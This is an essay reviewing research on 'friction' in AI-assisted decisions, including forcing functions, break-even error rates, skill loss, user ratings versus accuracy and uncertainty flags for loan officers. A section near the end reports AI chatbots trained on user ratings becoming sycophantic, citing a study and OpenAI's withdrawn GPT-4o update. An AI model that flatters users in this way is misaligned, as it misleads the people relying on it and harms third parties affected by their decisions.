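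If people resented any loss of access, the experts should have become less receptive too. Wolczynski and colleagues found that mental burden accounted for the difference. The experts seemed to find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment, and a selective AI required this less often. But the researchers did not experimentally vary this burden, so the explanation is less certain than the effect. They also measured how often people accepted advice, which doesn't show how much people liked the system.

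Ghosh and colleagues' experiment is more favourable to the design view because people found two questions about an AI's plan more helpful than one. They apparently didn't mind extra thinking when it seemed useful.

The 2021 experiment could in principle have compared useful work (the "update" design) with mere obstruction (the "wait" design). If users object to how friction is designed, they should rate waiting lower, but the two ratings did not differ significantly. With about 44 blocks of questions per design, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least roughly 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

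A better test would keep the thinking the same and change only the obstruction. All the loan officers would enter their own decision first. Half would then see the AI's recommendation immediately, and the other half would wait 30 seconds for it. The wait requires no further thought, so if the officers who waited liked their screen much less, they would be objecting to the delay.

A third group would use an ordinary explanation interface. If those officers still rated their interface highest, removing the delay would not be enough to make friction popular. That result is quite possible, since even the least irritating designs in the writing studies, drafting first and Engage-to-Unlock, made people work harder than an ordinary chatbot.

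## Does added friction improve decisions overall?

Forcing functions did not improve overall accuracy in the 2021 experiment. Someone who only wanted as many right answers as possible therefore had no reason to accept the extra step, so a loan officer who prefers the explanation interface may not be making a mistake.

Whether friction improves decisions overall depends mainly on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI is rarely wrong, friction like that in the 2021 experiment would probably lower overall accuracy. It could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one, or where people need to keep skills they might lose by relying on AI.

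### The break-even error rate

Friction affects accuracy in two ways. On error cases, it raises the share of right answers by a gain, g. On correct cases, it can lower that share by a loss, l, because people who think for themselves sometimes reject good advice. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, friction changes overall accuracy by

(e × g) − ((1 − e) × l),

which is above zero when

e > l ÷ (g + l).

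Suppose added friction raises users' accuracy by g when the AI is wrong and lowers it by l when the AI is right. The break-even error rate for the AI is then l ÷ (g + l). If the AI is wrong less often than that, friction lowers overall accuracy.

Buçinca and colleagues did not include accuracy on correct cases in their tables, but their other figures imply it, because the AI was wrong on exactly a quarter of the questions. For finding the carbohydrate source, the sums go like this:

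1. With explanation interfaces, people were right in 56% of all cases and 8% of error cases. Their accuracy on correct cases was therefore (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%.
2. With forcing functions, they were right in 57% of all cases and 27% of error cases, which gives (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67% on correct cases.
3. The gain is 27 − 8 = 19 percentage points and the loss is 72 − 67 = 5 points.
4. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (19 + 5), or about 21%.

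For the complete answer, the gain is 6 points and the loss about 4.7, so the break-even error rate is about 44%. The table applies these figures to AI systems of different accuracy, assuming the gain and loss stay the same.

| AI error rate | Change in sources found, per 100 cases | Change in complete answers, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.8 | −4.1 |
| 10% | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| 25% (as in the experiment) | +1.0 | −2.0 |
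| 40% | +4.6 | −0.4 |

These break-even rates are rough because they come from rounded averages. Rounding alone could put the first anywhere from about 16% to 25%, and the second from 34% to 53%. The researchers also didn't test whether forcing made people worse when the AI was correct. Based on the margins of error for overall accuracy, the loss in finding the source could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Friction would help at any error rate if there were no loss, but with a 12-point loss the AI would have to be wrong about 40% of the time for friction to break even.

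The calculation is simpler for a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan. An officer who rejects the AI's recommendation must choose the other option, which is correct exactly when the recommendation is wrong. The gain from added friction is therefore the fall in overreliance, and the loss is the rise in underreliance. A bank could estimate its own break-even rate from past applications with known outcomes.

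### More accurate AI and more expensive mistakes

The more accurate the AI, the fewer mistakes friction can help people catch. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the 2021 figures for finding the source imply that friction would gain about one right answer per 100 cases and lose nearly five. But those figures probably wouldn't hold for a more accurate AI. Its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would shrink the gain, and people may reject less of its advice if they know it is accurate, which would shrink the loss.

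So far this counts all mistakes equally. Suppose that missing one of the AI's errors costs k times as much as going wrong on a case the AI had right. The break-even error rate becomes

l ÷ (k × g + l).

If k is 5, the rate falls from 21% to 5% for finding the source, and from 44% to 13% for the complete answer. On the figures for finding the source, friction is justified for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time only if a missed error does at least five times as much harm. For an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a missed error would have to do 26 times as much harm.

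A bank can set k to the cost of a default divided by the cost of losing a good customer only if the AI's mistakes are mostly bad approvals and the officers' own mistakes are mostly unnecessary refusals. If the AI instead tends to refuse good applicants, and officers who think for themselves tend to approve bad ones, each right answer gained through friction brings in a good customer, but each one lost means a default. Friction could then lose the bank money even if it led to more right decisions.

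A 30-second wait also costs about 33 cents if an officer's time costs $40 an hour. That is trivial next to a default on a $20,000 loan. But if a right answer were worth only $1, a gain of 19 percentage points would be worth at most 19 cents per case, so the wait wouldn't pay for itself even if the AI were always wrong.

### Partial explanations

In experiments, showing only part of the AI's reasoning reduced overreliance compared with showing no explanation, but *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations did less well than full ones. These results are sometimes taken as support for friction, but a designer who already showed full reasons would have made overreliance worse by hiding some of them.

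The likely reason is that partial explanations take more work to check. The effort of checking also mattered in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Someone checking a route through a network can follow a full explanation step by step, but with a partial one they have to work out the missing steps first. Some people will do that, but others will just accept the answer.

This fits a pattern that Sander de Jong, who led these experiments, describes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). Participants engaged with the forcing function when they felt able to reason through the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If that holds more widely, friction will improve decisions least in the hardest cases, where people need the most help and may also be least able to tell that the AI is wrong.

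### Working against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2021 experiment, and two of the same researchers worked on it. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of rules, with all the information they needed on the screen. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but worse one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored 1 and an acceptable one scored 0.5.

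The main experiment kept the results of 316 people, who treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, others used the "update" design and answered first, and the rest had no AI or a mixture of designs. Half saw on-screen timers, including one that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. Overreliance here includes following the AI's recommendation of a medicine that was acceptable but not the best.

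| Measure | Explanation interface, no timers | "Update", no timers | Explanation interface, timers | "Update", timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Overreliance | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| Seconds per alien | 76 | 79 | 41 | 55 |

Without timers, neither overreliance nor accuracy differed significantly between the designs. This partly fails to replicate the 2021 result, but it isn't decisive, because the five-point gap in overreliance has a margin of error of about 11 points. The true effect could be zero or as large as the 16 points found in 2021. Swaroop and colleagues also suggest that unfamiliar logic puzzles may make everyone think carefully, in which case a forcing function would add little.

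With timers, answering first did significantly reduce overreliance, but it still didn't significantly improve accuracy, and the work took significantly longer. At these speeds, someone with the explanation interface would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, while someone with the "update" design would treat about 22 and score 17. Without timers, both would score about 12. A hospital with a queue of patients might therefore do better with the explanation interface, if the extra mistakes aren't too serious.

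Time pressure also had a lasting effect. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with timers kept working much the same way without them. A loan officer who learns to rush through a busy morning may keep rushing in a quiet afternoon, with or without a forcing function.

Answering first may also harm professionals' decisions more when the AI is right. Swaroop and colleagues cite research with radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and others, which suggests that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after working out their own answer. De Jong cites a trial in which access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model outperformed them. If professionals already ignore good advice, a design that makes them more attached to their first answer could do them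 more harm than it did the volunteers in 2021.

Forcing can still improve overall accuracy in some tasks, as we would expect if the break-even rate varies between them. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction.

### Making people wait for help with an essay

Time matters even more when a task requires reading. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors considering a settlement offer from a company that had contaminated the water supply. Participants read seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer.

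Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot with access to the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. Having it only at the end works somewhat like a long forcing function, because people have to start alone. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on the documents' trustworthiness, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. To test recall, participants summarised the main idea of each document from memory, for up to seven points.

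| Average | AI at the start | AI throughout | AI at the end | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Recall, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end did significantly worse than those who had it at the start or throughout. Many said they didn't have enough time left to use it effectively. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly. The abstract's claim that early access helped when time was short is therefore better supported than its claim that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time. The analysis clearly shows that the effect of timing depends on how much time people have.

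People with 30 minutes got the same total score with late access to the chatbot as with no chatbot, so the benefit seems to have come from working alone. Late access did make the essays more balanced. People with late access made about as many arguments as those without AI, but the gap between the number of arguments for and against the settlement was significantly smaller (3.4 compared with 4.4). One participant decided first and then asked the chatbot for the pros and cons.

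These essays had no recommendation that people could wrongly accept, so we can't use them to estimate a break-even error rate. They do suggest that the loss from friction depends heavily on the deadline. A bank that adds a forcing function without giving officers more time per application may end up with officers who have neither read the file properly nor had time to use the AI.

### Whether interrupting people is enough

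In a 2022 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman criticised research on forcing functions. Such studies first disappointed her: "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" She admitted that her reaction partly reflected her field's prejudice in favour of difficult problems and clever solutions.

Her more substantial objection is that "stop and think" explains too little. People can be careless for different reasons and react differently to an interruption, and an average effect hides these differences. She also expects the harder problems to involve people who are already thinking but start from mistaken beliefs. A 30-second pause won't help a loan officer who wrongly believes that applicants with steady past income never default.

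The best reply came from a commenter, who said that these easy interventions aren't always so easy. The commenter described driving to work for 45 minutes and realising in the car park that they had paid no attention to the journey. People rarely interrupt themselves, which raises the question of why. The 2021 figures support this reply. On cases the AI got wrong, people with forcing functions did much worse than people without AI. If carelessness were the whole problem and a pause cured it, the two groups should have done equally well.

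The most useful idea from the discussion is to treat interruption as a baseline. If just making people pay attention improves decisions by a certain amount, a new kind of explanation should improve them by more. Hullman adds that researchers should credit the interruption, if that is what worked, rather than the sophisticated explanation that came with it.

The 2021 experiment can't separate the effect of the forcing functions from that of the explanations, because all three forcing functions came with the same explanations. A new experiment could do so by comparing four screens: a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and each of those with a forcing function. If the forcing function helped just as much without the explanation, then people weren't using it to study the explanation more carefully, and a bank could leave the explanation out.

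### Skills people need later

Measuring the quality of people's current decisions doesn't capture how well they will be able to decide later. People who solve problems with AI may get less practice, and friction might preserve some of it. A user who prefers the easier design could then be right about their current accuracy but wrong about what is good for them in the long run.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In each, about half the participants had a chatbot that would give them the answer on request. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip a problem or get it wrong without penalty.

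| Final three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were significant except for skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could pass that test without knowing fractions, so more weak participants stayed in their group. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before any of them had AI, and the gap in solving fell from 17 points to 6.

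The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems on their own and seen the right answers, so they may have done better because they had practised. Even the smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that AI made people worse than doing nothing would have. Whether AI harmed one group or practice helped the other hardly matters for a bank, since its officers will either get the practice or not.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. The people who asked for hints or clarification did about as well as those who never had AI. The groups had done similarly on the first test, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

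In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two board games. Participants played the end of a game of Connect Four or Othello with help from a chatbot that knew the best next move, then played similar positions without it. Those who explained their thinking to the chatbot tended to do better alone later (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for solutions tended to do worse (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, and better players may have had more thoughts to explain. The researchers had only crude measures of participants' earlier skill, such as a single move made before the chatbot became available.

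Neither team tested a forcing function. The closest experimental evidence is a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which both teams cite. High-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse without it afterwards, but a version designed to guide them rather than simply answer reduced the harm. This makes it plausible that the "update" design, which makes people practise on every case, would protect skills better than an explanation interface. A 30-second wait lets people practise but doesn't require them to.

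De Jong is more cautious. Most tests of forcing functions last a single session, and people who meet the same prompt every day may learn to click through it, as they do with security warnings. They might also come to depend on the prompt and stop checking their reasoning without it. Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after removing the AI, so it isn't clear how long the harm lasts either.

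Whether to count later skill depends on when people will need it. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and officers need their own skill only to catch those errors. If skipping practice made them 6 points less accurate on those cases, as in the second fractions experiment, the bank would lose 0.3 right decisions per 100. Based on the 2021 figures, friction would lose it 3.8 per 100. A small loss of skill is therefore a weak reason to use a forcing function with every experienced officer. It is a much stronger reason for a trainee, or for a bank that has to keep lending when the system is down, because officers must then decide every case themselves.

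## How much weight should users' ratings carry?

Across software in general, people tend to prefer the design they do better with, but the correlation is weak. It is probably weaker still for the mistakes that matter when an AI recommends and a person decides. Ratings are better evidence of whether people will keep using a design than of how well they will do with it. They should carry a lot of weight when users are the ones harmed by their own mistakes, and much less when a patient or a loan applicant is.

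### How well liking predicts performance

In 1994 Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy collected 113 cases from 57 studies that had measured both how well people performed with a system and how much they liked it. In about three-quarters of the cases, people preferred the design they performed better with. Sauro, in *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy*, gives the correlation between performance and preference in that work as 0.44. Nielsen and Levy thought a designer who chose by users' opinions had a reasonably good chance of choosing well. But they also warned that in many cases "users prefer systems that are measurably worse for them" (quoted in Pittas, 2002, *Usability Must Die*).

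Erik Frøkjær, Morten Hertzum and Kasper Hornbæk were more sceptical in *Measuring Usability* (2000). In their experiment, 87 people solved 20 information-retrieval tasks. Frøkjær and his colleagues found no general correlation between accuracy, speed and satisfaction, and recommended that researchers measure all three.

Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested raw data from 386 studies for *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* and obtained 73 usable datasets. Of these, 39 measured both satisfaction and effectiveness (mostly error rates or whether people completed the task). The average correlation between the two was only 0.16, though it was positive in 86% of the studies. Users' preferences were still somewhat informative, since error rates were about 13% with the interfaces people preferred and 18% with the others.

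Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found much stronger links in data from 90 tests that companies ran on their own products. The tests included more than 2,000 people, mostly doing office tasks such as filing an expense report.

The table converts each correlation, r, into the probability that the higher of two ratings goes with the better performance. If ratings and performance are both normally distributed, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 50% when there is no correlation.

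| Source | Correlation of ratings with performance | Higher rating goes with better performance |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Levy | 0.44 | 65% |
| Hornbæk and Law | 0.16 | 55% |
| Sauro and Lewis, ratings after each task | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sauro and Lewis, ratings after the whole session | 0.24 | 58% |

We can learn little from the company figures about how people choose between designs, because in nearly all of those tests each person used a single product. The figures show that people are less happy with tasks they fail, not that they prefer the better of two designs. Nielsen and Levy compared designs, but worked only from published summaries. In their analysis, a design that was slightly better and slightly preferred counted as much as one that was far ahead on both.

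There is also reason to expect a weaker link for AI advice. Hornbæk and Law separate errors along the way, such as clicking on the wrong menu, from errors in the finished result. Errors along the way slow people down and are hard to miss. Sauro and Lewis point out that people may not even know about errors in the result, so these can't affect satisfaction much. They also observe that few of the errors in standard usability tests are errors in the result.

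Accepting a wrong recommendation is an error in the result. When the loan officer approves the applicant who is about to lose their job, nothing on the screen shows the mistake. The general usability figures therefore probably overstate how well liking a screen predicts catching the AI's mistakes. In six of the studies in Hornbæk and Law's sample, people estimated their own accuracy. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.22 with their actual accuracy, which was not significantly different from zero.

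### When researchers ask

Sauro and Lewis suggest that ratings given at the end of a session also reflect things outside it, such as the brand or past experience with the product. They give the example "I think that I would like to use this system frequently", which is almost word for word the preference item in the 2021 experiment. That item was a reasonable way to ask about future use, but a poor way to find out how people felt about a particular decision.

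When users give their ratings matters less than the drop from 0.51 to 0.24 suggests. The first figure averages seven ways of calculating the correlation, while the second uses only one. With the same method for both, the figures are 0.42 and 0.24. They also come from partly different tests. Among 325 people who gave both kinds of rating, ratings given after each task had a correlation of 0.43 with task completion, and ratings given at the end had a correlation of 0.35.

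A small experiment shows how a later impression can differ from what happened. In *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective*, Raghavan and Perlman (2000) had people look up answers in four ways, two online and two on paper. They said how confident they were in their answers as they worked, and rated each method's speed and accuracy at the end.

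| Measure | Linked web pages | Keyword search | Cross-referenced paper | Indexed paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time (seconds) | 83 | 107 | 121 | 105 |
| Speed, rated afterwards | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Right answers | 77% | 78% | 76% | 77% |
| Confidence during the task | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Accuracy, rated afterwards | 8.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Indexed paper was about as fast as keyword search and just as accurate, but people remembered it as much slower and less accurate. Their confidence during the task was a better guide, since they were significantly more confident when they were right. Their later ratings most closely matched the designer's guesses about which method would be fastest. Perhaps participants shared the designer's belief that online tools must be better, and relied on it when they had to remember four methods at once.

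A bank could copy the better question and ask officers after each file how sure they are of the decision. That would measure confidence rather than liking, but an officer who has just read three true reasons for a wrong answer may be very sure of it. Raghavan and Perlman's experiment didn't test this situation, because none of its participants received plausible bad advice.

People can also be wrong about why they want AI help. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 descriptions of emails that varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance and the type of email. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs and chose the email they would rather have AI help with. Afterwards they ranked the four factors by importance.

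On average, people ranked urgency first, but their choices correlated with effort (0.60) and not with urgency. They wanted help with the emails that were hard to write, which fits the view that users avoid mental effort, but they told themselves they were short of time.

Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. The average ranks were 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, so people thought the two mattered about equally. A rule based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices. A rule that ignored the rankings and weighted all four factors equally did slightly better, at 58.9%, and one based on behaviour predicted 61.3%. These differences are small, and the choices were hypothetical.

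Ratings may be more useful when the questions are more specific. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* reports an experiment in which 134 industrial decision-makers used either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. Participants found the chatbot less demanding overall, but it did not consistently improve their accuracy. When asked about later decisions, they did not prefer to rely on the chatbot alone. They seem to have judged ease and reliability separately, at least when asked about each.

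### The case for listening to users

The practical argument for ratings is that a design does no good once people stop using it, or find a way round it like the participants who padded their prompts with repeated letters. A rough formula is

benefit = extra errors caught when people use the design properly × share of decisions in which they do.

Suppose officers catch 19 more of the AI's errors per 100 error cases with a strict forcing function than with an explanation interface, as in the 2021 experiment, and 10 more with a milder one. Suppose also that after six months they still use the strict design properly on 40% of files and the mild one on 90%. On the rest, they click through without thinking and catch no more errors than they would with an explanation interface. The strict design would then help them catch 19 × 0.4 = 7.6 extra errors per 100 error cases, and the mild one 10 × 0.9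 = 9. The strict design would do better than the mild one only if officers used it properly on more than about 47% of files.

These shares are invented, and we can't estimate the real ones from low ratings alone. The best-known evidence that opinions predict use is Fred Davis's *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). Davis found that people's reported use of a program had a correlation of 0.63 with how useful they thought it was and 0.45 with how easy they found it. The same people reported both their opinions and their use, which probably inflates the correlations. Still, usefulness had the stronger correlation, so officers may keep using a step they find tiresome if they believe it helps them.

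Hospitals provide the clearest field evidence. Many prescribing systems interrupt doctors with a warning when an order looks dangerous. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Alerts that are dismissed nine times in ten barely interrupt anyone. But many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often right, and the figures don't show how often clinicians acted out of irritation rather than good judgement.

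One remedy is to make the alert harder to dismiss, but this can delay treatment that patients need. Brian Strom and colleagues tested such an alert in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). The alert nearly blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the comparison group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

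In the trial, people complied with friction they couldn't bypass, so a low rating doesn't mean a design will fail if an employer can impose it. But the clinicians who wanted to override the alert were sometimes right. Users may complain about friction because it appears in the wrong cases, and a designer who dismisses all complaints as laziness will miss that.

The other argument for ratings concerns autonomy. Someone writing their own emails may prefer to finish early and accept a few worse sentences. They know how much they value their time, and a designer who makes them wait overrules a choice that affects hardly anyone else. This argument is strong as long as people know what they are giving up and don't mistake ease for quality.

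### When someone else bears the error

Users' ratings leave out the people with the most to lose. A loan officer's rating reflects the 30-second wait, the extra click and the tedium, but an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses never rates the software. The same is true of a patient whose doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis. Showing officers their own results would not solve this, because other people suffer the consequences of their errors.

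One view is that designers should judge a system by how well people perform with it, not by how they rate it. Bailey (1993) made a general version of this argument long before current AI systems. He objected to judging a system by asking users whether they liked it, as if the customer were always right, and argued that only performance tests can ensure acceptable performance. He also thought teams usually lack the time to optimise both liking and performance, so they have to know which one they are working on.

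Third parties don't always gain from friction. The four patients in the warfarin trial were third parties, and so is the next patient waiting while a doctor sits through a delay. The argument supports measuring what happens to patients and applicants, including the harm that delay does to them.

Defenders of ratings can accept most of this. They can argue that a safeguard has to be one people will use, without claiming that ratings measure decision quality. Their opponents also have to account for bypassing, because a safeguard that officers click through doesn't protect applicants. The two sides still disagree about what to do when a disliked design works even after allowing for bypassing. If the decision is about somebody else's loan or treatment, the bank or hospital should keep the design. It can then use ratings to help choose among designs that are accurate enough, but a high rating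 should not make up for missed errors.

European law takes a step in this direction. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, these people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output. The article doesn't prescribe forcing functions or set a limit on overreliance, so a provider might try to comply with a warning and some training. The experiments on friction offer little evidence that awareness alone would be enough.

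The duty does not apply yet. An amending law has moved the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The first date covers the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. The second covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

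### Products chosen for approval

A company that sells loan software learns within days whether loan officers like it. Wrongly approved loans turn into defaults months or years later, and few banks could trace them to a screen's layout. Wrongly refused applicants go elsewhere and leave no record of the mistake. Even a company that cares about accuracy will therefore know far more about whether officers like the software than about whether it helps them decide correctly, and will tend to make the software more likable.

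*Current practice in measuring usability* (Hornbæk, 2006) reviewed 180 usability studies and found that 40 neither measured nor controlled whether people did the task correctly. Some of those studies may have had good reasons for this, but a team relying on them would not know whether a popular design led to right answers.

Choosing the design users like best can widen a small gap between liking and performance. Suppose a company tests ten designs and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings and performance are normally distributed across designs, the chosen design's rating will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average. With Nielsen and Levy's correlation of 0.44 between ratings and performance, its performance will be only 0.44 × 1.54 = 0.68 standard deviations above average, less than half of what the company would gain by choosing on performance. If the correlation between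 ratings and how well users catch the AI's errors were −0.2, the chosen design would be about 0.3 standard deviations below average on error-catching, and testing more designs would make that result worse.

Users' ratings now shape AI models as well as their interfaces. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. If people favour answers that agree with them, training will push the model towards agreement, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

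Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to sycophantic AI in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again.

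This resembles the trade-off that Buçinca and colleagues claimed for forcing functions, and the evidence is better because the experiments varied the answers themselves instead of correlating ratings with performance. However, a quarrel has no established correct answer, and some participants may have been in the right. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. As with the loan, some of the harm falls on someone who gives no rating, in this case the other person in the quarrel.

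In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update because users who tried it early had seemed to like it.

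It is harder to show that commercial pressure has kept friction out of AI products. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) blame a commercial belief that the best experience has no friction. They used a language model to classify 1,223 research papers on how people use AI, and classed 67.3% of those from early 2026 as favouring AI that is easier to use. But academic papers are weak evidence about what companies do, and a paper on saving effort may not oppose friction that prevents mistakes. Xu and colleagues also ran no experiment on whether users approve of frictionless products. The commercial argument rests mostly on companies' incentives, along with cases like OpenAI's in which a company has described its own mistake.

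## How designers can reduce overreliance without losing users

Designers can make the AI's mistakes easier to spot, or add friction only where the benefit is likely to justify it. Both ideas are promising, but few studies have measured their effects on both decisions and ratings. The adaptive system with the best results had information about whether the AI was right, which no real system has. A bank that adopts any of these designs should therefore test it on its own loan officers.

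### Making mistakes easier to spot

In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers to hard mazes when they saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and they gave up a little pay to see it. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, describe similar aids for other tasks:

- **Critiques:** the AI points out possible flaws in its own answer. People found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries with this help.
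- **Arguments on both sides:** people checking a claim see reasons to believe it and reasons to doubt it. This improved accuracy by about 20% in cases where a one-sided explanation was wrong.
- **Background facts:** the screen adds relevant information from outside the AI's training data. People agreed with 47% of wrong answers when they had these facts and 61% when they didn't.
- **Highlights:** the screen marks the words the AI was least sure of. In a study of people researching cars, this more than doubled accuracy, especially when the AI was wrong.

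The evidence on how users rate these designs is less complete. Highlights did not make the experience worse in the car study. Critiques can lower people's opinion of the AI's answers, but that may be a fair response to seeing more of its mistakes. The review doesn't report how much people liked being given background facts, but it does report that the facts made them more confident in their own judgement, even when the facts were wrong.

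Small differences in design matter too. Programmers worked faster, and their code passed more tests, when highlights marked the code they would probably need to edit. Highlights on the code the AI was least sure of didn't help.

Links to sources may also help. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites research by Kim and others, who found that explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

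For the loan officer, the most useful aid might be a line beside the recommendation that reads "Not used: letter from employer, last page". The line doesn't need to appear when the system has used the whole file.

### Adding friction only to some cases

The difficulty with using forcing functions only where they are likely to help, as Buçinca and her colleagues suggested in 2021, is knowing which cases those are. One option is to use the AI's own uncertainty, as Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, describe for loans:

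1. The model estimates the probability, p, that the applicant will repay.
2. The system converts p into an uncertainty score called entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The score is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. A probability of 80% gives 0.72.
3. If the score reaches a threshold set by the bank, the officer sees the recommendation with a yellow warning flag.

A flag alone is milder than a forcing function because the officer doesn't have to wait or do anything. But a bank could use the same trigger to start a 30-second wait or make the officer answer first.

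The score is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the applicants it rates at 80% repay. Approving such an applicant is then a mistake about one time in five. Sargeant and colleagues wrote a legal analysis, so they have no data on decisions or ratings, and they say it is uncertain whether such flags improve decisions in practice.

The 2021 results allow a rough estimate. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 decisions and the AI is wrong on 100 of them. Suppose also that friction affects the officers' accuracy as it did in the 2021 puzzle, raising it by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowering it by 5 points when the AI is right. Each case with friction takes 30 seconds longer.

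| Where the bank adds friction | AI errors among those cases | Errors corrected | Correct decisions lost | Net change | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 100 | 19 | 45 | −26 | 8.3 hours |
| 200 cases with a good flag | 60 | 11.4 | 7 | +4.4 | 1.7 hours |
| 200 cases chosen at random | 20 | 3.8 | 9 | −5.2 | 1.7 hours |
| 200 cases flagged by an AI that is often confidently wrong | 10 | 1.9 | 9.5 | −7.6 | 1.7 hours |

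With a good flag, friction slightly improves decisions instead of making them worse, and it takes a fifth of the time. But the gain is only about four more right decisions in 1,000. If fewer than 42 of the 200 flagged cases are AI errors, the bank would make more right decisions without friction.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Loan officers respond to friction as people did in a meal puzzle with about ten options. The 5-point loss is itself uncertain. If it were zero, the good flag would gain 11 decisions, and if it were 12 points, the flag would lose 5.
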